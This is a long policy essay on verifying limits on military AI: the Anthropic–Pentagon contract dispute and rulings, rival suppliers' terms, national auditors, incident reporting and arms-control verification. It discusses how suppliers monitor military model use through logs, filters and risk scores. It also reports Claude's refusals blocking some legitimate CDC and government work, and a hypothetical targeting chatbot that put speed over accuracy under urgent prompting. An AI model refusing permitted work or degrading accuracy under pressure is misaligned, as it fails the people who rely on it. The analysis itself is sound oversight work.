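Trained refusals are the only technical safeguard that stays with the model wherever it is deployed, and they can rely only on what can be inferred from a request. Suppose a user asks which of forty vehicles in a set of images match a description. The request would look the same whether an officer will check the answer or a program will pass it straight to a drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's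 prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Even a supplier that sees every request may not recognize a breach. Fifty analysts who each type one request a minute produce 3,000 an hour. If the log shows 100,000 in an hour, a program must be sending most of them, but its task could be harmless, such as sorting orders for spare parts. The text of the requests would help reveal mass surveillance, because it would contain names and addresses. An autonomous attack is harder to recognize, because the record of whether a person approved the strike is kept in a different system.

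Filters would narrow the search, but someone would still have to check the false alarms. If the military sent a million requests a day and a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 1,000 false alarms to check daily. At five minutes each, this would take about ten people with security clearances working full time.

Some uses leave no trace in the model's military logs. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that one of the measures against Anthropic would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for a national security system. The finished software could run without Claude, and Anthropic would have no way to see what it did.

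### From a usage policy to a blacklisting

For about two years, Anthropic's limits on military use caused little trouble. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

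In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Under such a clause, the supplier adds no limits beyond the law, and in practice the government's lawyers decide what the law allows. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order also implied a review of the department's earlier restraints.

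Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company believed AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address". Amodei wrote that the proposals reflected how the models behave and that he was not questioning the department's operational expertise.

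The two sides met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

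Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said current technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

President Trump responded the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He wrote that the country would never let Anthropic "DICTATE HOW OUR GREAT MILITARY FIGHTS AND WINS WARS", and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for those that depended on it. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. The government later conceded that this ban had no legal basis. Claude was still part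 of Maven when the war with Iran began on February 28.

The formal designation followed in early March. In a four-page memo supporting it, Michael argued that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an official could understandably take it as a requirement to ask permission.

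Michael also complained about an Anthropic executive who had raised a concern with a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The California court could not tell from the record whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic had no logs of its own, so it could not have used them to settle the question.

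### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and each led to a separate case, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress wrote one of the laws in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The other, from 2018, covers supply chain security.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the 2010 law, which covers covert sabotage, to an open disagreement about contract terms. The government had also changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the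 risk of future updates. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion on the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in wartime procurement. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the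 company's opinions on regulation.

The rulings disagree about the government's motives and how much risk Anthropic posed, but less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic could shape Claude's behavior before delivery, which worried Katsas, but could not interfere afterwards, which persuaded Lin. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had ever broken the two limits.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

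In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that fell around the start of September. The move was still under way on September 11 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, but a replacement within eight months suggests that a single supplier has limited leverage.

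### What OpenAI and Google accepted

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The public knows these companies' terms only from company statements and press reports, so unpublished clauses could include audit rights.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that it would run the models in the cloud rather than on weapons, keep control of its filters, and involve staff with security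 clearances. It argued that these measures would let it verify that nobody crossed its limits.

OpenAI's arrangement gives a supplier a better chance of noticing a breach than any other made public. However, Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so even a filter that worked perfectly might detect few breaches. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, which would protect it against a looser new directive but would not make the 2023 version stricter. Anyone enforcing the surveillance clause would also have to show that the surveillance was intentional, which is rarely possible from logs alone.

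Amodei was much harsher, calling the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the customer, and he did not have to show how the filters performed. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon has published evidence either way.

Google agreed in April to let the government use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. Under the reported terms, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its filters when the government asks. None of the reported terms would let Google or anyone else detect a breach. xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-use standard in February. Under that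 standard alone, a supplier has no limits of its own to check.

The contract's wording would matter even with perfect logs. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. If an officer approves a plan and an agent then picks the individual targets, the supplier and the Pentagon could read the same log and disagree about whether anyone broke the contract.

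### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can withhold money, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. An army that buys software from ten suppliers could have to fight under ten private lists of forbidden acts. A missile defense crew with one minute to decide has no time to ask a company for an exception. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Even a Lawfare article that criticized the measures against Anthropic accepted that Claude gave real cause for concern about the vendor's reliability.

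The democratic objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is a weaker reason to force a company to sell a product for a purpose the company considers unsafe. An aircraft maker can state a maximum load without taking over military decisions, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was largely a similar claim about what its product could do. Its limit on surveillance also reflected its judgment that existing law was inadequate, so the democratic objection is stronger there.

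Critics of both sides can argue that a limit protects no one if nobody can check whether it is followed. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits in February and ignored them in March, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak. The "any lawful use" standard has the same problem, because outsiders cannot see whether a particular use was lawful.

Even without verification, a written limit gives military lawyers something to enforce and gives an officer who sees a violation something definite to report. The Pentagon also fought hard to remove these limits, which suggests that it expected them to have some effect, though it may have objected mainly on principle. But these effects all depend on people inside the armed forces, and they do not give the supplier a way to verify compliance.

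### Letting someone else read the records

Claude Gov's risk scores were part of the missing evidence, and they already existed. Anthropic could not see them, so a cleared inspector could have read them without showing the company any military secrets. An inspector who reads records after an operation cannot veto it, which answers the government's main objection. The inspector's independence from the supplier also matters, because a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars from a customer has a reason not to look for breaches.

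Risk scores would only show an inspector where to look. To check a limit on autonomous weapons, the inspector would need the model's answers, the approval log and the times of the attacks. Suppose the model's output named the target in 1,000 attacks, and the log contains a matching approval before 990 of them. The inspector would then examine the other ten. The 990 approvals would still prove only that someone had formally accepted the targets. Liang describes a Senate committee's draft bill that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would make the comparison easier.

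Compliance with a specific limit would be much easier to check than compliance with "any lawful use". To find an attack that nobody approved, an inspector needs two complete logs with accurate clocks. To judge whether an attack was lawful, the inspector also needs the commander's estimates of military gain and civilian harm.

Such records could also settle factual disputes that the company and the public cannot resolve now. They would show what Claude did in the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about, and whether it proposed targets in Iran or only summarized documents. The inspector could give the supplier a short summary, such as the number of requests examined and the number that broke the contract, and keep the rest classified.

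A supplier that learned the military had broken its commitments could do little beyond ending the contract or withholding its next model. It could not switch off a model it had already delivered to a classified network. The finding could change how the military uses AI only if it reached someone with authority over the Pentagon.

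## Which national bodies could audit military AI in use?

Several public bodies already have the legal right to examine an armed force's secret records, and some can influence its budget or orders. None of the American ones has the standing task of checking whether people controlled AI-assisted attacks, and they differ greatly in what they could achieve.

| US body | Access to classified records | Independence | Power to compel change |
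|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Broad, but the secretary can block an inquiry on security grounds | Works inside the department; the president can fire the head | Recommends, and reports to Congress |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad, with exceptions for intelligence | Works for Congress | Recommends; can sue for records |
| Armed services committees | What the Pentagon supplies or they subpoena | Outside the executive, but partisan | Can write laws and limits on spending for Congress to pass |
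| Civilian-harm offices | Operational records of their own command | Inside the chain of command | Advise commanders |
| Military investigators | Nearly everything about one incident | Answer to senior commanders or officials | Recommend discipline and new procedures |
| Courts | Judges can demand evidence, but the government can claim state secrets | Strongest of the six | Binding orders, though they rarely judge strikes |

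### Auditors and committees

The Defense Department's inspector general has audited military AI. In 2020 the office found that military organizations and contractors did not consistently protect the data in their AI projects, and in 2022 it examined how officials monitored the contracts for Project Maven. Both audits dealt with management, not with whether analysts could spot a wrong target. The office's independence is fragile. President Trump fired the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen of his counterparts in other departments. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

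GAO is harder to intimidate, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president alone cannot remove them. Its main findings on military AI concern what AI the Pentagon owns and how it buys it. In 2022 GAO reported that the department's first inventory, which listed 685 AI projects, left out classified ones, and that the department had no complete plan for finishing it. An auditor cannot draw a random sample of all the systems in use from a list that omits the classified ones. In June 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. The department agreed to write some, but in 2026 Lugo and Davis still found gaps in the rules for buying AI software.

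Congress can compel the Pentagon to take steps that auditors can only recommend. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats. The Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has five sections that would limit officials' travel money. Another section would withhold funds until the Pentagon reports on its Software Acquisition Pathway, which Lugo and Davis studied, and revises how it applies the pathway. But committees can usually ask only about things they have heard of, and members of the president's party may not want to ask.

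### Investigators, civilian-harm staff and courts

Military investigators see the most evidence about a single strike. On August 29, 2021, a US drone in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, after the crew mistook him for a terrorist. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported about two months later. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, found no violation of the law, and recommended that strike teams include someone to challenge their assumptions. Everyone on the inquiry answered to the Pentagon, but it did explain the error publicly and recommend a specific remedy. The Minab investigation has so far not publicly done either.

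The Pentagon set up its civilian-harm program to learn from many strikes, including those that never made the news. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan in August 2022. The department then opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, placed specialists in the military commands, and issued an instruction in December 2023 that made the work a lasting duty. The US-led coalition against Islamic State had already done similar work, assessing thousands of allegations about its own strikes and acknowledging more than 1,400 civilian deaths.

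Under Hegseth, the department began to dismantle the program. Press reports in March 2025 described plans to close the policy office and the center, although Congress had required the center by law. Central Command's team had shrunk to one person by the time of the Minab strike. The instruction apparently still exists, since the Senate committee's bill would require a report on progress in carrying it out. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) still saw important gaps in Congress's measures to protect civilians.

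American courts have the strongest powers but mostly refuse to judge targeting. After US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, arguing that the government had wrongly linked them to terrorism. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the choice of target a political question. Courts are more useful in disputes that don't turn on targeting decisions. The lawsuit over Anthropic's contract revealed how the monitor in Claude Gov worked without either court having to examine an attack.

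### What Congress must learn about waivers

The secretary of defense must tell Congress whenever an official waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. This requirement is part of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary has 30 days to notify the defense committees in writing of the reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology it covers, and how long he expects it to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish it.

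If the Army fielded its armored-vehicle drone under a waiver, the committees would learn from the notice that the drone had not gone through the senior review. The notice need not include the drone's test results, but the committees could ask for them.

The duty also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so Hegseth could not avoid it by reissuing the rules under a new number. But a new directive could leave nothing to report. If Hegseth abolished the senior review for drones, for example, no drone would need a waiver, so Congress would receive no notice. Congress already receives no notice about weapons exempt from review or software that only recommends targets.

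A yearly report partly fills this gap. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary to report to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report must cover waivers, weapons still under review and any that officials refused to approve (DefenseScoop, 2024). The 2026 act added legal reviews to that list. According to AGORA, the requirement ends on December 31, 2029, unless Congress extends it.

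### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress was still working on much broader rules in December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9, and the House had passed its own on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each published a version. The bill was not yet law, and the provisions below come mainly from early-summer drafts, which the negotiators could change or drop.

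The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would in effect ban using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment. Liang lists requirements that make the phrase more concrete. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its attack, and the system must give them enough data to monitor it and have a fail-safe for manual control. An inspector could test all of these on the equipment, but the tests, like the existing senior review, would establish only what operators can do.

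The draft is also more favorable to autonomous weapons than some of its supporters suggest. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's contribution as blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain". But the separate bill behind that contribution, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026), guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". The bill that the committee mostly followed, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), makes it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), called the draft a step forward but said that oversight needed accountability mechanisms to be "meaningful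 rather than ceremonial".

The proposed incident reports could supply part of that accountability. The Senate draft would create a central repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House subcommittee's proposal for its own reporting program. Staff and contractors could report an incident if an AI system caused or could foreseeably have caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or performed much worse than it should, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

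The false report about the Chinese ship would clearly qualify as a near miss. Minab is less certain, because a contractor could say that Maven neither failed nor caused the harm. The definition would need to cover mistaken reliance on software as well as software errors.

The Senate draft would write the existing senior review into law and have the operational test office check that weapons work against adapting enemies. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would also have to give Congress details of its AI safety tests. The House's December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports.

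The House committee's bill would also require guidelines for software that only advises. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the guidelines would apply to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. They would cover programs like Maven, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out.

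### Reviewing a weapon again after it fails

Reporting an incident does not by itself change how soldiers use the system the next day. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a procedure for changing use after a report and illustrates it with two invented cases.

In one example, several platoons use the same model of drone for a month. The software misreads the pattern of local clothing from a certain angle, and the drones kill several civilians. Testers had checked local clothing, but not from that angle, and each platoon treats its case as an isolated accident. In the other, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a targeting chatbot urgently. The chatbot treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and the officers approve civilian targets until an outside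 organization exposes the errors.

Most existing rules would not trigger a new legal review in either case, because only people's knowledge of the system changed, not the system or its surroundings. Kwik would make new knowledge alone a trigger. Belgium already comes close, since its forces must re-evaluate a weapon if relevant information appears after the review.

The data would come from surveillance after attacks, records of civilian harm, and automatic logs of the system's inputs and outputs. Units would share their reports with neighboring units as well as their superiors, so that someone could spot patterns no single platoon would see. Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that American post-strike assessments often lack resources and focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim.

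Commanders would respond to the findings at once, acting on the broadest plausible explanation. In the drone case, a commander might ground the drones, fly them only where surveillance had found no local civilians, or use them only to defend against attacks in empty areas. Checking that nobody nearby wore distinctive clothing would not be enough, because nobody could yet establish from the field reports that clothing was the cause. Legal reviewers would work more slowly and could ban the drone from whole regions. Kwik would suspend the chatbot immediately and probably retire it even after engineers had found the cause, because a model that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation.

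Kwik offers this as good practice, not as existing law, and assumes that armies act in good faith. But Kwik also argues that a commander who did not know of a risk cannot have had criminal intent, so an army that gathers few reports may protect its commanders better than one that gathers many. This is a strong reason for an outside auditor to check the procedure. An inspector general could sample known misidentifications, count how many reached the legal reviewers, and measure how long the drones kept flying unchanged.

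### Air crashes and airstrikes

Kwik compares automatic logs to the black boxes of commercial aircraft, and civil aviation has the whole system his proposal needs. The independent US National Transportation Safety Board recovers the recorder, looks for causes instead of blame, and publishes recommendations for everyone who flies the same aircraft. The board cannot enforce its recommendations, but Congress can. It investigated the January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people, and the Senate committee's bill has a section on carrying out the recommendations the board made to the Pentagon.

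The comparison with airlines fails in war partly because a strike on the wrong truck can look like a success, the enemy may control the site, and publishing the fault would help the enemy. Airlines also lose their own passengers and crew in a crash, while the people killed in a mistaken strike usually belong to the other side.

Aviation's separation of safety investigations from blame is also difficult to copy. Pilots and mechanics speak more openly when investigators are not preparing a prosecution, but a state cannot promise silence about a possible war crime. The US Air Force separates the two for its own crashes by running one confidential investigation for safety and another for legal purposes and the public. It could do the same for AI errors.

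### Britain and Canada

Britain has similar bodies, but Parliament has weaker access to operational secrets than Congress. The National Audit Office has a legal right to government documents and examines whether departments spend money well, but it is not allowed to question the merits of policy. *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee report on AI in weapons published in December 2023, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. A House of Commons defense subcommittee published a report on military AI in January 2025, which mainly examined whether Britain had the skills and industry to develop it. The committees can make recommendations and embarrass the government, but they cannot order a unit to stop using a program.

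Ministry of Defence rules from November 2024 require senior officers to take responsibility for AI projects and their ethical risks. According to Kwik, Britain also repeats its legal review of a weapon after any change in the weapon's use or capability. This requirement is useful for software. It would have covered a change like Maven's, from analyzing video to targeting, if the ministry had treated the software as a means of warfare and somebody had reported the new use. But the ministry supervises these checks itself. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article from the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns that secrecy, dependence on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt.

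A judge-led inquiry can go further. In 2022 the government set one up to examine alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013. It can compel witnesses and hear secret evidence in closed sessions. But it began about a decade after the events, and the BBC has reported that special forces staff deleted data from a server before military police could examine it. The case did not involve AI, but an inquiry into targeting software would depend even more on stored data.

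Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an outside reviewer with unusually wide access, can see almost any document except cabinet confidences. Its mandate covers the intelligence work of the armed forces, but its recommendations do not bind the military. It could probably examine the intelligence behind a target more easily than the strike itself.

Canada also leads a working group on accountability with Portugal, under the Political Declaration. West (2024) wrote *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* to support that work. She argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that commanders mainly need predictable systems, training and discipline. Kwik's cases pose a difficulty for this argument, because nobody could have predicted the drone's fault from its tests. The commanders would have needed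 reports from other units to learn how it behaved.

### Do audits cost too much time?

Military officials can fairly object that auditors work too slowly for software that changes every few weeks. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated after six months. GAO often takes about a year to produce a report, and by then the version it examined may no longer be in use. Audits also use scarce resources. A surveillance drone filming the results of an attack cannot search for new targets at the same time, and the analysts who study the footage may be the same people who prepare targets.

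An audit done after an attack does not delay that attack. Restricting a system once errors appear does slow operations, and that delay has to be weighed against the errors the restriction prevents.

Suppose ten platoons each make two drone attacks a day, and a hidden fault makes the drone hit the wrong object once in 40 attacks. A single platoon would see an error about every 20 days and would need 60 days to see three. If the platoons pooled their reports, they would have three after about six days. Pausing the attacks then would prevent about 12 of the 15 errors expected in a month. If engineers needed three days to fix the fault, the platoons would forgo 60 attacks. These figures hold only if somebody notices each error.

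Whether 60 attacks are worth more than 12 errors depends on what the drones are doing. If they are the only defense against an armored assault, a commander may reasonably keep using them, and switching off a missile defense system because of a rare fault could be reckless. If the targets can wait three days, the case for continuing is very weak. A commander could also pause only some of the attacks. If half take place in open country without civilians, the drones could keep flying there, and the commander would give up only 30 attacks.

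## Could states verify one another's compliance?

Unlike national auditors, who can ask a unit for its logs, a foreign government usually has to judge from outside. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look alike and differ only in their software. Kallenborn contrasts this with nuclear programs, which need conspicuous equipment, such as cascades of centrifuges, to enrich uranium.

Gubrud and Altmann consider a ban on every armed drone straightforward to verify, because most armed drones have no room for a crew and inspectors could easily tell them from piloted aircraft. But armies that now use drones by the million will not give them up, so any realistic agreement would have to restrict how armies use drones.

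### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Libya's UN-recognized government, which Turkey supported, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating soldiers. The drones it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way. According to Kallenborn, he acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

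The panel described what the drones' programming allowed but did not identify a particular attack in which no operator was connected. Its main task was to monitor the UN arms embargo on Libya, and a wrecked Kargu-2 proved that somebody had brought a Turkish weapon into the country. The wreck is weak evidence of whether a human controlled the drone, because the Kargu-2 has a radio and can work with or without an operator.

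Other evidence has similar limits. A video from the ground would show a drone diving at a truck, which looks the same in both modes. Soldiers who survived could describe how long the drones followed them and whether their own side was jamming radio signals, but they could not know whether someone several kilometers away was watching a screen. The drone's memory might reveal its settings, if the memory survived the explosion and the manufacturer had not encrypted it.

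A radio recording would probably be the best evidence an outsider could get. If a receiver close to the drone picked up no control or video signal during the last two minutes, no operator could have chosen the target in that time. The operator might still have locked the drone onto the truck three minutes earlier, as pilots in Ukraine do. Investigators would need a recording of the whole flight to rule this out. Kallenborn adds that states may intercept orders or discussions about using autonomy, though sharing these would risk revealing how an intelligence service listens.

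The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the drones were in Libya and could attack autonomously, but neither that evidence nor Turkey's denial establishes whether they did.

### What inspectors could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts, experts solved the problem by measuring neutrons. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their radiation patterns differed and inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening them. The paper finds no equivalent measurement for AI. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from the European think tank cep, explains that a hardware inspection would fail because two systems with identical chips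 and code can behave very differently depending on how their developers trained them.

Chemical weapons inspectors look for substances and the equipment that makes them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an international organization in The Hague sends inspectors to check the declarations and take samples. Nerve agents leave breakdown products in soil and blood that can remain detectable for weeks, so inspectors can investigate attacks as well as factories. After the August 2013 attack on Ghouta, Syria, a UN team reached the area within about a week, during a civil war, and confirmed that sarin had been used, though its mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker.

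Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile, have its nose cone removed and count the warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, so inspectors could compare what they saw with the latest data exchange. But inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although it was not formally at war with the United States. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

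The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines has no standing inspectors. Its parties publish yearly reports on their stocks, the mines they have destroyed and mined areas, and they must make violations a crime at home. A network of campaigners and researchers does much of the checking and publishes the Landmine Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired thousands of small antipersonnel mines into the area around Izium while Russia occupied it. Researchers could recognize the type on sight, and Ukraine's own reports had already listed millions of them. Under the treaty, a state cannot complete its withdrawal during a war, but Ukraine declared its participation suspended in 2025.

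Some methods used to verify arms control treaties would also work for military AI. States could give each control station and each large drone an identification number, as they did with missiles. They covered warheads during inspections to protect secrets, and could withhold part of a sealed record for the same reason. Groups that collect drone wreckage could monitor compliance for autonomous weapons, as the Landmine Monitor does for mines.

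Autonomy does not leave a physical trace the way a chemical weapon does. Sarin contaminates the ground whether or not the attacker wants it to, while an autonomous attack leaves evidence that no human made the decision only if someone has built a system to record such decisions. Küsters and Conradie would have a treaty prohibit systems that lack an audit trail connecting their outputs to human decisions, instead of defining autonomy. An inspector could check compliance by choosing an attack and asking for its trail, and a state could no longer answer every question by saying that no record exists.

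### Seven ways to check a rival

| Proposal | What it could detect | What a rival would learn | In a war between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data declarations | Weapons in the field that nobody declared | Types and approximate numbers | New reports would probably stop; old ones stay useful |
| Observed exercises | Too few operators; controls that do not work as described | Tactics and responses to jamming | Would stop |
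| Shared test standards | Poor or missing test results, if states publish them | Which conditions the tests cover | Each side could keep testing alone |
| Incident hotlines | Nothing directly; they carry explanations | That something went wrong | Could continue if both sides answer |
| Challenge inspections | Undeclared weapons or missing recorders | Software, equipment and readiness at a base | Would stop, unless both accepted a neutral team |
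| Treaty body with sealed records | Altered records; attacks with no human order | Times of attacks; contents of any opened record | Deposits could continue; opening would probably wait |
| Limits on computing power | Large undeclared data centers or chip purchases | Location and capacity of data centers | Satellite observation only |

A declaration is most useful when someone can contradict it. If a state declares that a drone has no autonomous mode and investigators find target-selection software in a wreck, the state has to explain the difference. Küsters and Conradie also propose that developers publish the results of standardized adversarial tests, which probe how a model behaves in military and crisis scenarios. They accept that states could stage the results. A compliant state and a cheating one might then publish equally good reports, and a rival could not tell from them which state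 was complying. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, and Küsters and Conradie regard it as a danger for every pathway they propose.

An exercise is harder to fake if observers can change it. European states already invite foreign observers to land exercises above certain thresholds, such as 13,000 troops. At a drone exercise, observers who counted 60 drones and three operators could ask how three people choose 60 targets. They could also ask the host to cut the radio link in mid-flight to see whether the drone turns back as promised. This test would also show a potential enemy how to stop the drone, so armies would probably allow it only with allied observers or older equipment.

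Shared test standards would reveal less. If every state reported errors per 300 independent trials, in agreed weather and with agreed decoys, their results would at least be comparable. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help, because its standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments can refer to them without exposing a classified program. It also disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for agreements, arguing that the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which takes years. This is persuasive for staffing and training requirements, which change slowly, but less so for tests of a particular model, since the drones in Ukraine may receive new software within weeks.

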